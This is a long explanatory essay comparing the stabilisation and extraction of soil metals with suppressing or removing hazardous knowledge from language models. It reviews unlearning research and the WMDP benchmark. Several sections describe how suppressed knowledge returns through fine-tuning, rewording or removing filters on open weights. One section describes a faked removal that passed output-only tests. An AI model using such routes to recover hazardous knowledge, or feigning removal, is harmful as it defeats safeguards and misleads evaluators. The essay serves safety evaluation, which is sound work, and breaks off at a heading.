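# Suppressing or removing hazardous knowledge in language models: a comparison with stabilising or extracting pollutants in soil

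## What are stabilisation and extraction, and what could they mean for a language model?

Phytoremediation uses living plants to treat pollution. On soil that contains toxic metals, it takes two main forms. In phytostabilisation, plants and soil additives hold the metal in the soil, so that less of it reaches water, crops and people. In phytoextraction, plants draw the metal up into their stems and leaves, which growers harvest and remove from the site.

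Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar choice. Their models learn some hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks. A developer can make this knowledge hard to access or can try to remove it from the model. The usual methods have names such as "refusal training" and "unlearning", but you can't tell from a method's name whether it removes the knowledge or only makes it harder to access.

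### Two remedies in one Belgian town

Zinc smelters have operated in north-east Belgium since the end of the nineteenth century and have left cadmium, zinc and lead in about 280 square kilometres of soil. In *Phytoremediation of heavy metal contaminated sites*, Ruttens, Vangronsveld and colleagues estimate that digging up this soil and burying it elsewhere would cost about 1.6 million euros a hectare, or some 45 billion for the whole area. Because of this expense, researchers are interested in using plants instead, and they have tried both stabilisation and extraction in the town of Lommel.

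One site is a former maize field on sandy soil, 500 metres from a smelter and out of production since 1999. Thijs, Witters and colleagues (2018), in *Tobacco, Sunflower and High Biomass SRC Clones Show Potential for Trace Metal*, grew tobacco, sunflower, poplar and willow there to find out which would remove the most metal. The topsoil under the tobacco and sunflower held about 4 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, compared with a threshold of 2 for farmland in Flanders.

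Phytoextraction works because the channels through which roots take in nutrients are not very selective. *Phytostabilization* (Bolan, Park and colleagues, 2011) explains that cadmium can enter through the routes that serve calcium and zinc, and that some of it then moves up into the shoots. The amount of metal removed each year is the weight of the harvest multiplied by the concentration of metal in it. Ruttens and colleagues calculate that 18 tonnes of maize per hectare in Balen, with 2.7 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, contain about 49 grams of cadmium. Removing that amount from the top 25 centimetres of soil lowers the concentration there by 0.016 milligrams per kilogram a year. Growers therefore look for crops that combine high yield with high uptake, but extraction is still slow.

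The other site, Lommel-Maatheide, is where a smelter ran from 1904 to 1974. The ground was bare, with 10 to 70 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram of soil and as much as 20,000 of zinc. In 1990 three hectares were treated with compost and beringite, an alkaline ash from burning coal refuse, and then sown with metal-tolerant grasses. Five years later Vangronsveld, Colpaert and Van Tichelen (1996), in *Reclamation of a bare industrial area contaminated by non-ferrous metals*, found healthy vegetation, and water drew up to 70 times less metal out of the treated soil than out of untreated soil. This treatment is phytostabilisation, which Ruttens and colleagues describe as "not a technology for real clean-up".

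In acid soil, hydrogen ions compete with metal ions for binding sites on clay and organic matter, leaving more metal dissolved in the soil water, where roots can reach it. Lime or an alkaline ash reduces the acidity, which frees binding sites and also makes some of the metal settle out as solid compounds. Phosphate reacts with lead to form a compound that barely dissolves. Compost adds organic matter, which can bind to a metal ion at more than one point, and copper binds this way more strongly than cadmium does. The plants' roots take up and retain some metal, and also draw up water that would otherwise carry metal down to the groundwater. Plant cover keeps wind and rain from carrying soil away, and people and animals from touching it.

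*The Use of Plants for Remediation of Metal-Contaminated Soils* (Vassilev, Schwitzguébel and colleagues, 2004) describes additives that loosen the metal for extraction and others that bind it for stabilisation. The 2026 review *Integrated Assessment of Heavy Metals in Mining-Affected Soils in China* recommends extraction where pollution is light to moderate and the metal is mobile. It recommends stabilisation for heavily polluted, high-risk ground, partly because this allows time for a more thorough treatment later. The same plants can sometimes do both. Bolan and colleagues mention poplars that stabilised a heap of boron-polluted sawdust and took up so much boron that their cuttings could have fertilised orchards short of it.

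### Total content and the share that does harm

A site manager can either hold metals in place or move them, because metals are elements and cannot be broken down. Microbes can turn a pesticide or a fuel into harmless substances, but they cannot do this to cadmium. Bolan and colleagues call metals "immutable". *Atmospheric Particulate Matter as a Carrier of Pb, Cd, and Ni* (Grădinaru, Popa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about lead, cadmium and nickel, which change their chemical form, solubility and location but do not degrade. Even when plants release mercury or selenium into the air as vapour, they only move it somewhere nobody controls.

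Stabilisation makes sense because the danger doesn't depend only on how much metal the soil contains. *Total content* is all of the pollutant in the soil. Laboratories approximate it by digesting a sample in hot aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid. *Bioavailability* is the share that living things can take up under present conditions. Laboratories estimate it with a much gentler liquid, such as a weak solution of calcium chloride. The two measurements differed widely on the Lommel field. Calcium chloride drew out about 5% of the cadmium and about 0.1% of the lead (0.15 of some 142 milligrams per kilogram). Thijs and colleagues remark that lead in soil rarely causes problems for farming, even where it exceeds the legal threshold.

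A pollutant that is locked up today may not stay that way. *Bioaccessibility* is the share that could become available with time or a change in conditions. The distinction between bioavailability and bioaccessibility comes from Semple, Doick and colleagues (2004), in *Defining bioavailability and bioaccessibility of contaminated soil and sediment is complicated*. A bioavailable substance is free to cross an organism's cell membrane at a given moment, while a bioaccessible one could cross it if the organism had access. Hodson, Vijver and Peijnenburg (2011), in *Bioavailability in soils*, find the distinction useful because it accounts for time. They also describe how conditions affect availability. Most metals dissolve more readily as soil becomes more acidic. When a flooded field runs out of oxygen, iron and manganese minerals dissolve and release the metals attached to them.

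Organisms can do the unlocking themselves. Tecon and van der Meer (2008), in *Bacterial Biosensors for Measuring Availability of Environmental Pollutants*, give the example of a bacterium that feeds on a poorly soluble pollutant: as it uses up the dissolved part, more dissolves from the solid. (Toxicologists often use "bioaccessible" more narrowly, for the share of a swallowed pollutant that digestive juices release. For cadmium and lead in soil that share is often between 10% and 40%, according to *Human Health Risk Assessment From Exposure to Toxic Metals in Soils*.)

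A regulator who looks only at total content will tend to overestimate the risk, which can waste money on treatment. Switzerland alone has listed some 50,000 polluted sites, of which Tecon and van der Meer count about 4,000 as possibly dangerous, and there is not enough public money to treat them all. Looking only at present bioavailability can underestimate the risk, since soil that passes the test this year may fail it after a flood. Semple and colleagues therefore considered the bioaccessible share the better guide for risk assessment. Grădinaru and colleagues add that a short-term fall in extractable metal does not by itself show that the risk has fallen for good, because drought, fire, overgrazing or a change of land use can make the metal mobile again. A stabilised site needs regular monitoring and sometimes more additives.

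The choice of measure can change a remedy's estimated cleanup time by an order of magnitude. Thijs and colleagues estimated that the best willow variety at Lommel would take about 60 years to bring total cadmium down to the legal threshold, but about 5 years to bring extractable cadmium down to the level of unpolluted soil.

### What a language model holds

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Nobody enters facts one by one. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller body of data. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline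 harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as the primary safeguard against malicious use.

Language models learn dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge during pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, give synthesis routes in biology and attack techniques in cybersecurity as examples, and stress that such knowledge is stored in the same weights as ordinary biology and computing. This makes unlearning hard, because unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. It usually starts from two collections of text, a forget set representing what the model should no longer show and a retain set representing what it should keep.

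For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from research papers in PubMed. They had also assembled a retain set of harmless biology, but found that unlearning worked better with general text from Wikipedia, because material too close to the forget set retaught the model the unwanted knowledge. As a result of using the general text, the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

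It also matters who holds the weights. A company that keeps a model closed runs it on its own servers, so it can filter users' questions and the model's answers, and repair the model when a safeguard fails. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, change them and run the model without supervision. Whoever does so can remove an external filter, and people routinely fine-tune such models for their own purposes. A stabilised soil site depends on monitoring. The company can do the equivalent for a closed model, but there is no one to do it once the weights are public.

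Researchers need to measure whether any of this reduces danger, but they can't reasonably publish an exam on how to build a weapon. The standard substitute is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues describe it as 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by specialists and checked by at least two experts from different organisations. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

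WMDP's questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover closely related knowledge. In biology, its makers sort knowledge into levels, from textbook facts about cells, through expert virology such as the techniques for rebuilding viruses, to instructions for a weapon. WMDP tests the middle level, on the theory that someone without that knowledge cannot reach the top level. As a check, the makers held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least for question-answering.

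A high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may still lack the reasoning to turn separate facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge. This inference is fair for a model nobody has tampered with but weaker for one trained specifically to do badly, and Li and colleagues allow that a model may hold more knowledge than its answers show. A plain WMDP score is closer to the calcium chloride measurement than to the aqua regia one, because it measures what the model produces under present conditions.

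### The question in two vocabularies

A treatment for polluted soil may stabilise the metal or extract it. In this comparison, stabilising the metal corresponds to suppressing hazardous knowledge in a language model, and extracting it corresponds to removing that knowledge.

| Soil | Language model |
|---|---|
| Total content: all the metal in the soil | All the hazardous knowledge in the weights |
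| Bioavailable share: what living things can take up now | What ordinary questions bring out |
| Bioaccessible share: what could become available later | What could come out after a change, such as a cleverly built prompt or further training |
| Stabilise: bind the metal and leave it there | Suppress: make the knowledge hard to elicit while it stays in the weights |
| Extract: carry the metal off the site | Remove: leave the weights without the knowledge, so that getting it back takes about as much training as learning it afresh |

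No established theory links the two fields, so the comparison is an analogy that needs testing. It would be useful if treated models behaved like treated soil, with knowledge that stays suppressed in normal use and becomes accessible again when conditions change. One weakness is that a chemist can dissolve a soil sample and measure its cadmium, but no equivalent test exists for the knowledge in a model's weights. The top row of the table therefore names something that researchers can only infer from how a model behaves under pressure and how quickly it relearns the material.

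In October 2026, Jin and colleagues used a similar image for language models, comparing a pretrained model to a glass of water in which green (general knowledge) and red (hazardous knowledge) have mixed. They say existing methods try to make the water look green without changing the mixture. Their own method uses a model with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The router acts as a filter, directing the hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, which the developer removes before releasing the model. This closely resembles extraction, with the removal of the experts corresponding to the harvest.

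The comparison with glass implies that the knowledge is still in the model, and not everyone has agreed. In 2024, Li and colleagues presented unlearning as removal. They argued that even if an attacker gets past an unlearned model's safeguards, the knowledge is no longer there. Jin and colleagues class the same family of methods as suppression, along with refusal training. They report that ordinary fine-tuning restored most of what the strongest of these methods had taken off a model's WMDP biology score. They are promoting a rival method, but a score that recovers after training on ordinary data is hard to reconcile with the knowledge having left the weights.

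## How well does each remedy work on real soils?

Stabilisation can cut the available share of a metal by half or more within months, and in some trials part of the effect has lasted for over a decade. There is much less evidence that extraction works. *The Phytomanagement of Trace Elements in Soil* (Robinson, Bañuelos and colleagues, 2009) noted a "conspicuous absence" of successful field trials and commercial operations. *Using plants to remediate or manage metal-polluted soils* (Nascimento, Biondi and colleagues, 2021) still found few successes for extraction but cited several for stabilisation, mainly on mine waste and old industrial land.

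### Binding the metal

A long-running trial of stabilisation began in March 1997 in Joplin, Missouri, on soil with about 2,400 milligrams of lead per kilogram. Researchers treated plots with phosphoric acid to bind the lead in a phosphate mineral. Small children face the greatest risk from such soil because they swallow it, so Ryan, Scheckel and colleagues (2004), in *Reducing Children's Risk from Lead in Soil*, fed the soil to young pigs and measured the lead in their blood. With phosphorus at 1% of the soil, the lead was 29% less bioavailable than in untreated soil after three months and 71% less after 32 months. In a preliminary test on fasting adults, the share of swallowed lead that reached the body fell from 42% to 13%. The fall was smaller in rats, about 40% at 32 months, and their blood lead did not differ significantly from that of rats fed untreated soil.

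Later work at Joplin suggests that such effects can last. *Long-Term in Situ Reduction in Soil Lead Bioavailability* reports mouse tests of soil sampled up to 16 years after treatment. Lead was still significantly less bioavailable where the treatment had combined phosphate with either iron oxide or compost made from sewage sludge.

Phosphate worked better at Joplin than at most sites. Mayer, Basta and Scheckel (2022), in *Using phosphate amendments to reduce bioaccessible Pb in contaminated soils*, pooled 44 studies that measured how much lead dissolved from treated soil in a simulated stomach. On average, phosphate lowered that amount by about 25%, but single treatments ranged from a 98% fall to a 50% rise. The few field soils in the collection averaged a 54% fall. Soil polluted by old paint and leaded petrol, the usual sources in cities, averaged a fall of only 11%.

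Some of this variation may come from the test itself. At Joplin, the artificial stomach test showed no improvement between three and 32 months, although the pigs absorbed much less lead from the later samples. Ryan and colleagues also warn that phosphate and lead can react during a laboratory extraction, so the test can create some of the change it is meant to measure.

A treatment that binds one pollutant can release another. ITRC, a coalition of American state regulators, says in *Using Bioavailability Methods to Evaluate Remedies* that phosphate may make arsenic more bioavailable. Bolan and colleagues note that reducing a soil's acidity, which helps to bind cadmium, can put more arsenic and chromium into solution. Cost still makes treatment in place attractive. At one lead site described by ITRC, the US Environmental Protection Agency spent $29 million on some 2,600 homes, or about $11,000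 each. The agency had named phosphate as a cheaper alternative if research showed that it worked, and six years of studies there found reductions of up to 40%.

### How long the binding lasts

Few trials run long enough to show whether metal stays bound. *Effects of biochar-based amendments on enzyme activity, microbial biomass, and bacterial communities*, for example, describes a field trial of charcoal-based additives for binding cadmium. The trial lasted one rice season before a farmland renovation scheme destroyed the plots.

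A trial near a smelter in Jiangxi, in southern China, ran much longer. In *The Immobilization Mechanism of Inorganic Amendments on Cu and Cd*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared lime, metallic iron and attapulgite (a clay mineral). They sampled field plots about 12 years after a single application and ran a six-month indoor test on soil from the same place. The table shows how the amount of copper and cadmium extracted by a weak calcium chloride solution changed compared with untreated soil.

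| Additive | Cadmium, 6 months (indoors) | Cadmium, 12 years (field) | Copper, 6 months (indoors) | Copper, 12 years (field) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | −55% | −3% (not significant) | −96% | −2% (not significant) |
| Metallic iron | −32% | −41% | −6% | −19% |
| Attapulgite | −94% | −41% | −90% | −8% (not significant) |

Lime had the best early result for copper, but its effect had vanished by the end. Lime works by making the soil less acidic (raising its pH), which the region's acid rain counteracts. In the indoor test, lime raised the soil's pH from 4.2 to 5.5, but after 12 years the pH of the limed plots was only 0.24 higher than that of untreated ground. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar dose of lime, in which the benefit was clear within three years and gone after seven.

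Iron still bound cadmium even though the soil was as acidic as untreated soil. The treatment lasted because metallic iron rusts into oxides whose surfaces bind metal, and these oxides stayed in the soil. The iron plots still contained far more of them than neighbouring plots. Iron also took much more material than lime. If the top 20 centimetres of a hectare weigh 2,600 tonnes, the doses are about 5 tonnes of lime, 30 of iron and 52 of attapulgite.

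Climate affects how often a site needs treating again. *An Assessment of the Feasibility of Phytoextraction* (Santa-Cruz, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) compares two regions polluted by copper smelters. In semi-arid central Chile, one application of lime was enough for plants to establish themselves and persist. On Russia's rainy Kola Peninsula, the soil needs lime periodically.

Robinson and colleagues estimate that densely planted trees need two to five years before they draw up enough water to limit downward seepage. In their simulations of poplars, seepage then stopped in summer but continued in winter, even in a dry climate. Deep roots can also open channels that carry polluted water down to the groundwater.

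### Chemical time bombs

In the Jiangxi plots the metal gradually became available again, but some soils can release it quickly. Stigliani's *Chemical Time Bombs* (1991) is named for the "delayed and sudden occurrence of harmful effects" when slow changes in the environment mobilise chemicals stored in soil or sediment. Acid rain, for instance, uses up the minerals that neutralise acid. The pH hardly changes until those minerals run out, and then it drops fast.

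Stigliani models the simplest case as a step function. Y is the stress on the soil, such as the acid or metal reaching it, and V is the soil's vulnerability, which rises as the soil loses its capacity to bind pollutants. There is no harm while Y is below 1/V, and the full effect appears once Y reaches 1/V. A soil can therefore cross this threshold without any new pollution. For example, a soil that loses organic matter in a warmer climate becomes more vulnerable, and metal that has been harmless for decades may start to move.

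Stigliani's main example is aluminium, which occurs naturally in soil and does not leach while the pH stays above about 4.2. Forest soils in central Europe absorbed acid from industry for some two centuries before the pH in parts of them fell to that level. They then began to leach aluminium, a possible cause of the forest dieback of the early 1980s. Scandinavian soils, which had less capacity to neutralise acid, had the same problem about fifty years earlier, and Stigliani argues that this should have been a warning.

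Oxygen can also cause soil or sediment to release metals. Harbour mud contains almost no oxygen, and metals in it form sulphides that hardly dissolve. When workers dredge the mud and dump it on land, air reaches it and bacteria turn the sulphides into sulphates, which dissolve much more easily. Stigliani reports such problems in Rotterdam and at harbours on the Mississippi. *Effect of Drying on Heavy Metal Fraction Distribution in Rice Paddy Soil* cites a study of river sediment in which the easily released forms of copper, zinc and lead increased as conditions became more oxidising. Flooding can instead release metals held by iron and manganese minerals. A site manager therefore has to know which form the metal is in to judge whether drought or flooding could release it.

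Most of these examples involve metals that the soil or mud had bound naturally, so they are only indirect evidence about deliberately stabilised sites. The chemistry is the same, though, and mining land is especially at risk. *Integrated Assessment of Heavy Metals in Mining-Affected Soils in China* explains that metals normally become less available as they age in soil, but that acid mine drainage and the oxidation of pyrite, an iron sulphide, can disturb this process.

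### The arithmetic of extraction

Extraction avoids the problem of later release for whatever metal it takes away. The difficulty is how long this takes. At a constant rate of uptake,

years = metal to remove per hectare ÷ (crop mass per hectare per year × metal concentration in the crop).

Suppose a grower wants to lower cadmium from 5 to 1 milligram per kilogram in the top 20 centimetres of soil. At 2,600 tonnes of soil per hectare, that means removing 10.4 kilograms. A crop of 5 tonnes per hectare with 100 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram removes half a kilogram a year, so the cleanup would take about 21 years. These figures are illustrative and assume a plant that accumulates cadmium well. The maize in Balen, which held about 49 grams of cadmium per hectare, would take more than 200 years.

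Uptake falls over time, however, because plants take the easily available metal first. If yearly removal shrinks in proportion to the cadmium left in the soil, the example takes about 42 years instead of 21. Robinson and colleagues ran a model that also included a realistic spread of roots. In it, a crop that initially removed 5 kilograms of metal per hectare a year took 50 years to halve a concentration of 50 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 12 years at a constant rate. Halving 800 milligrams per kilogram took 797 years, compared with 192.

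A four-year experiment by Rees, Sterckeman and Morel shows this decline. They grew alpine pennycress (*Noccaea caerulescens*), a small plant that accumulates exceptional amounts of cadmium and zinc, in lysimeters, containers of soil that let researchers collect the water draining out. Santa-Cruz and colleagues report that the first crop contained 3,057 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram, the third 852 and the fourth 435. Total cadmium in the soil fell from 17 to 10 milligrams per kilogram with the first crop and to 8.8 by the third, and the fourth made no measurable difference. The experiment's result is among the best on record for cadmium, but the soil still contained more than four times the Flemish threshold for farmland.

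Results from pot trials look better. After seven crops of another accumulator, *Sedum plumbizincicola*, total cadmium in one potted soil fell from 8.7 to 0.9 milligrams per kilogram. Roots reach nearly all of the soil in a pot but miss some of it in a field, and Robinson and colleagues point out that the most polluted patches may poison the plants meant to clean them. If a regulator applies the limit to every patch, the grower must also continue until the worst one passes.

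Many sites contain several metals, and few plants accumulate more than one or two. Santa-Cruz and colleagues mention *Sauropus androgynus*, a shrub that could clean up the zinc in one soil within 25 years but would need over 1,000 for the lead. Nascimento and colleagues think plants must finish within about 25 years to compete with conventional methods such as digging the soil out. The willows at Lommel would take some 60 years, more than twice that limit.

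### Chelating agents

Plants can take up only dissolved metal, so researchers tried to dissolve more of it with chelating agents, molecules that bind a metal ion at several points and keep it in solution. In the 1990s, several teams added the synthetic chelating agent EDTA to lead-polluted soil and grew crops that accumulated more than 1% lead in their above-ground parts. Nascimento and colleagues recall that commercial use seemed only a few years away.

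The agent loosens metal throughout the soil, but the roots collect only some of it, and rain carries the rest down towards the groundwater. EDTA breaks down slowly, so this continues after the harvest. Metal that did limited harm while locked up in the topsoil ends up in water that people may drink. Santa-Cruz and colleagues consider groundwater pollution inevitable with any such agent, unless the treatment takes place off the site or in a dry climate. Researchers have largely abandoned EDTA for this purpose.

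Soil microbes break down citric acid quickly, which reduces the danger. On land polluted with car battery waste, citric acid cut the estimated time for maize to bring lead below the legal limit from 85 years to 19. A citric acid trial with buckwheat elsewhere still gave an estimate of 166 years. Nascimento and colleagues suspect that the dose explains much of the difference, since the maize trial used eight times as much acid per kilogram of soil. Treating the top 20 centimetres of a hectare at the larger dose would take about 20 tonnes of citric acid.

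### What happens to the harvest

Extraction moves the metal into harvested plants, which then need treatment or disposal. In the worked example, 21 harvests produce about 105 tonnes of dry plant matter containing 10.4 kilograms of cadmium. That is far less to handle than 2,600 tonnes of soil, but it is still toxic waste. Animals may also eat the crop before harvest, which brings the metal into the food chain.

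In the usual plan described by Robinson and colleagues, an operator burns, ferments or gasifies the plants to reduce their volume, then stores the residue in a sealed landfill or recovers the metal from it. Cadmium vaporises fairly easily, so an incinerator needs to catch it before it leaves with the smoke. One study found that most existing waste incinerators could burn such plants safely. Another option is to heat the plants without oxygen, which drives off the cadmium and leaves clean ash.

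Recovering metal from harvested plants makes most sense for nickel. Ash from some nickel-accumulating plants contains 6% to 16% nickel, compared with about 3% in ordinary ore. Plants harvested for cadmium or lead normally go into storage, so the metal still has to be contained, but in a much smaller volume and at a site chosen for the purpose.

### Taking out only the soluble share

Because full extraction takes so long, some researchers aim to extract only the metal that dissolves easily. They call this *bioavailable contaminant stripping*. As with stabilisation, the goal is to lower the available share while leaving most of the metal in the ground. For a former wood-treatment site, Santa-Cruz and colleagues calculate that crops would need around 9,000 years to halve the total copper, but only 5 to 20 years to halve the exchangeable copper, the loosely held part that plants can reach.

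How long the gain lasts depends on how fast the soil refills the soluble pool. In one study of urban soils, plants contained on average 2,000 times as much copper as was dissolved in the soil water, so the solid part of the soil must have kept releasing more. In the pennycress experiment, extractable cadmium fell from 311 to 51 micrograms per kilogram. The starting amount was only about one kilogram per hectare, yet the plants took up around 20 kilograms, most of which must have come from less soluble stores. Stripping works where this resupply is slow, but a later rise in acidity can speed the resupply up again.

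It is also hard to be sure that the plants removed the metal. Santa-Cruz and colleagues compared the amount of metal lost from the soil in repeated trials with the amount in the plants. In one arsenic trial the soil lost 1,230 kilograms per hectare and the ferns held 25, which leaves 98% of the loss unexplained. In a cadmium trial the soil lost 3 kilograms and the plants held 1.3. Some metal may have washed deeper into the soil or run off the surface, and uneven pollution can make two soil samples differ even when no metal has left.

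Santa-Cruz and colleagues describe these losses as falls in the soluble fraction. At least some of the figures must refer to total metal, because the pennycress experiment's listed loss of 24 to 27 kilograms of cadmium per hectare is far more than the soluble cadmium ever present there. Either way, they are right that a study claiming extraction should account for where the metal went. Anyone who claims to have removed knowledge from a language model should similarly account for what happened to it.

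The two remedies can also work together in the same planting. Nascimento and colleagues cite a field trial in which willow, poplar and alder lowered cadmium and zinc in the worst spots while holding arsenic, lead, copper and nickel in place. In 1998, a dam holding mine waste failed at Aznalcóllar in southern Spain and polluted more than 2,000 hectares. Workers removed the most contaminated topsoil, and planting and soil additives then reduced dust and leaching from what remained. The land now links two nature areas.

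### Fukushima

The farmland around Fukushima is a larger case of the same combination. The nuclear accident of March 2011 spread radioactive caesium, which clay holds so firmly that most of it stayed in the top few centimetres. Japan's agriculture ministry tried extraction with sunflowers that summer, but the plants took up only about one part in 2,000 of the caesium in the soil. Scraping off about 4 centimetres of topsoil removed roughly three quarters of the caesium, and the authorities chose this method.

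Much of the farmland kept its topsoil, and farmers treated it with potassium fertiliser. Caesium resembles potassium chemically and enters rice through the same routes, so rice with plenty of potassium takes up less caesium. Farmers aimed for at least 25 milligrams of exchangeable potassium, measured as potassium oxide, per 100 grams of soil. Fukushima Prefecture began testing every bag of rice in 2012. That year 71 of about 10 million bags exceeded the legal limit of 100 becquerels per kilogram, and from 2015 none did. Potassium contributed to this decline, as did radioactive decay and the slow binding of caesium to clay. Crops take up the potassium and rain washes it away, so farmers have to keep testing the soil and adding more where it runs low.

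Trucks have carried about 14 million cubic metres of stripped soil and other waste to an interim storage site around the wrecked power plant. Japanese law requires final disposal outside the prefecture by March 2045, but the government had not chosen a site as of 2025. It wants to use the less radioactive soil, about three quarters of the total, under roads and in other public works. In July 2025 it put a small amount in the garden of the prime minister's office in Tokyo to show that this is safe. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so a little under half of it will be left by the 2045 deadline.

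## How can removed knowledge be told apart from suppressed knowledge?

The knowledge that ordinary questions elicit from a model corresponds to the bioavailable share of a metal in soil. If researchers train the model a little further and ask again, whatever returns corresponds to the bioaccessible share. No test of a model is equivalent to the hot acid that dissolves nearly all the metal in a soil sample, so researchers have to infer removal from repeated failures to recover the knowledge.

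### What a low score shows

Developers usually judge unlearning by a low score on the forget set straight after treatment. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that a model that still holds the material and a model that no longer works can get almost identical scores on this test. They put the model Yi-6B through a hundred successive rounds of unlearning by training it on random labels instead of the correct ones. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0.1% with small adjustments to the weights, and to 0.0% with larger ones. After brief further training, it rose to 80.8% in the model with small adjustments but only to 4.3% in the other. The larger adjustments had also ruined the rest of the model, whose accuracy on the retain set ended at 2.8%, down from 65.5%.

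For this reason, Xu and colleagues call forgetting usefully irreversible only when further training fails to restore the model's performance on the forget set and its performance on everything else stays near the original level.

Even the available share of a model's knowledge depends on how the tester asks. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and cannabis, and asked each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. One method they tested was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP and which scrambles a model's internal signals on the unwanted text. After RMU, a small Google model answered 7.3% of the open-ended questions correctly and 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones, which had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Indirect questions can also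 recover more than direct ones. In tests of five unlearning methods, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions needing several steps of reasoning often recovered more than single-step questions did.

### Intended removal and actual removal

A method designed to remove knowledge may not succeed. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. The main method intended for removal is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the model less likely to output the forget set. Another trains an assistant model on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change in its weights from the main model's weights. Methods intended for suppression are designed to work even if the knowledge stays. They include training a model to refuse or to give wrong answers, scrambling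 its internal signals, and filtering its inputs or outputs.

A method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent mostly acts as suppression in practice, because carefully worded prompts and further training can bring the knowledge back. They know of no theory that guarantees removal in a language model and no conclusive way to verify it.

Researchers disagree even about what some methods are intended to do. Ren and colleagues list RMU under suppression, although its developers presented it as removal. A more useful approach is to define removal and test for it. The literature offers three standards: the treated model matches one retrained without the data, it relearns the data as slowly as a model that never saw it, or it cannot recover facts that the tester holds back.

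### Matching a retrained model

The retraining standard compares a model after unlearning with one trained without the forget set from the start. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the formal definition compares distributions of models. If D is the training data and F is the forget set, unlearning should produce the same distribution of models as training from scratch on D without F, or one within a stated distance of it.

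Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should keep the term "machine unlearning" for this standard alone. They object that papers often claim to delete the influence of data but show only that the model stopped answering, which a blanket refusal could also achieve. They see WMDP as measuring suppression of a capability, since it has no retrained model to compare with and no exact list of documents to delete. Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous, because the training data doesn't determine whether a request to forget bomb-making covers only the final instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

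Their case rests partly on what they call *derived capabilities*. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics. If the developer then teaches the model to refuse those problems, the model still has the skill it gained from the solutions. Unlearning should remove that skill too, because a model retrained without the solutions would lack it.

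Yoon and colleagues argue that the high cost of retraining a large model doesn't change what a claim of unlearning means. A developer who can't retrain can name a stand-in for the retrained model, such as a copy saved before the model saw the data, or describe the work as suppression. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualified use came with a definite guarantee.

This standard works well for deletion requests, where someone can list the documents. It fits hazardous knowledge less well, because it concerns the influence of particular documents and the danger comes from the knowledge itself. A retrained model may still answer a question about a pathogen because other documents contain the same information. Yoon and colleagues accept that an unlearned model should then answer it too, but that would not satisfy a developer worried about weapons.

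Comparison with a retrained model can also go wrong in practice. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught made-up facts to nine small models. They then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten, producing the retrained models that researchers usually lack. Many unlearned models came close to the retrained ones on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the same facts, they still gave the right answers about 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never been taught (a difference of 2.82 nats, the natural-logarithm unit). The retrained models also varied, as retraining the same model twice could change the probability for a single fact by a factor of about 2.5.

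Yang and Yeung also faked knowledge removal. They took models that contained the facts and lowered the score of each right answer just before output, which left the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, the fake passed every test based only on outputs.

A blank or garbled answer doesn't show that a model is equivalent to one that never learned the material. *RESTOR* (2024) corrupted a model's knowledge through further training, then tested whether unlearning restored the earlier knowledge. Gradient ascent did not do this well, but methods that train the model to prefer other answers were more promising.

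### Relearning as slowly as a newcomer

Two models can behave almost identically and still contain different knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to copy the outputs of a third that had never seen the forget set. One of the two had already learned the forget set, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the third model closely. When the researchers then trained all three on the forget set for 500 steps, the model that had learned it before relearned it quickly, while the other two were much slower.

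Relearning speed can therefore reveal knowledge that does not show in a model's outputs, but only by comparison with how long a model without the knowledge would take to learn it. Small experiments can include a model that never saw the data, but a large commercial model rarely has such a counterpart. The nearest substitute is a model pretrained on filtered data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that without this baseline, a given number of training steps does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) supplies the baseline by giving a retrained model the same fine-tuning. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent a database of linked facts as numbers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

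Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger examined one called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. When they searched widely enough over training settings, fine-tuning the RepNoise model gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original. A tester who tries only one learning rate may be measuring an obstacle that an attacker could easily get round. It is safer to try many settings and report the one that recovers the most knowledge.

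### Facts held back from training

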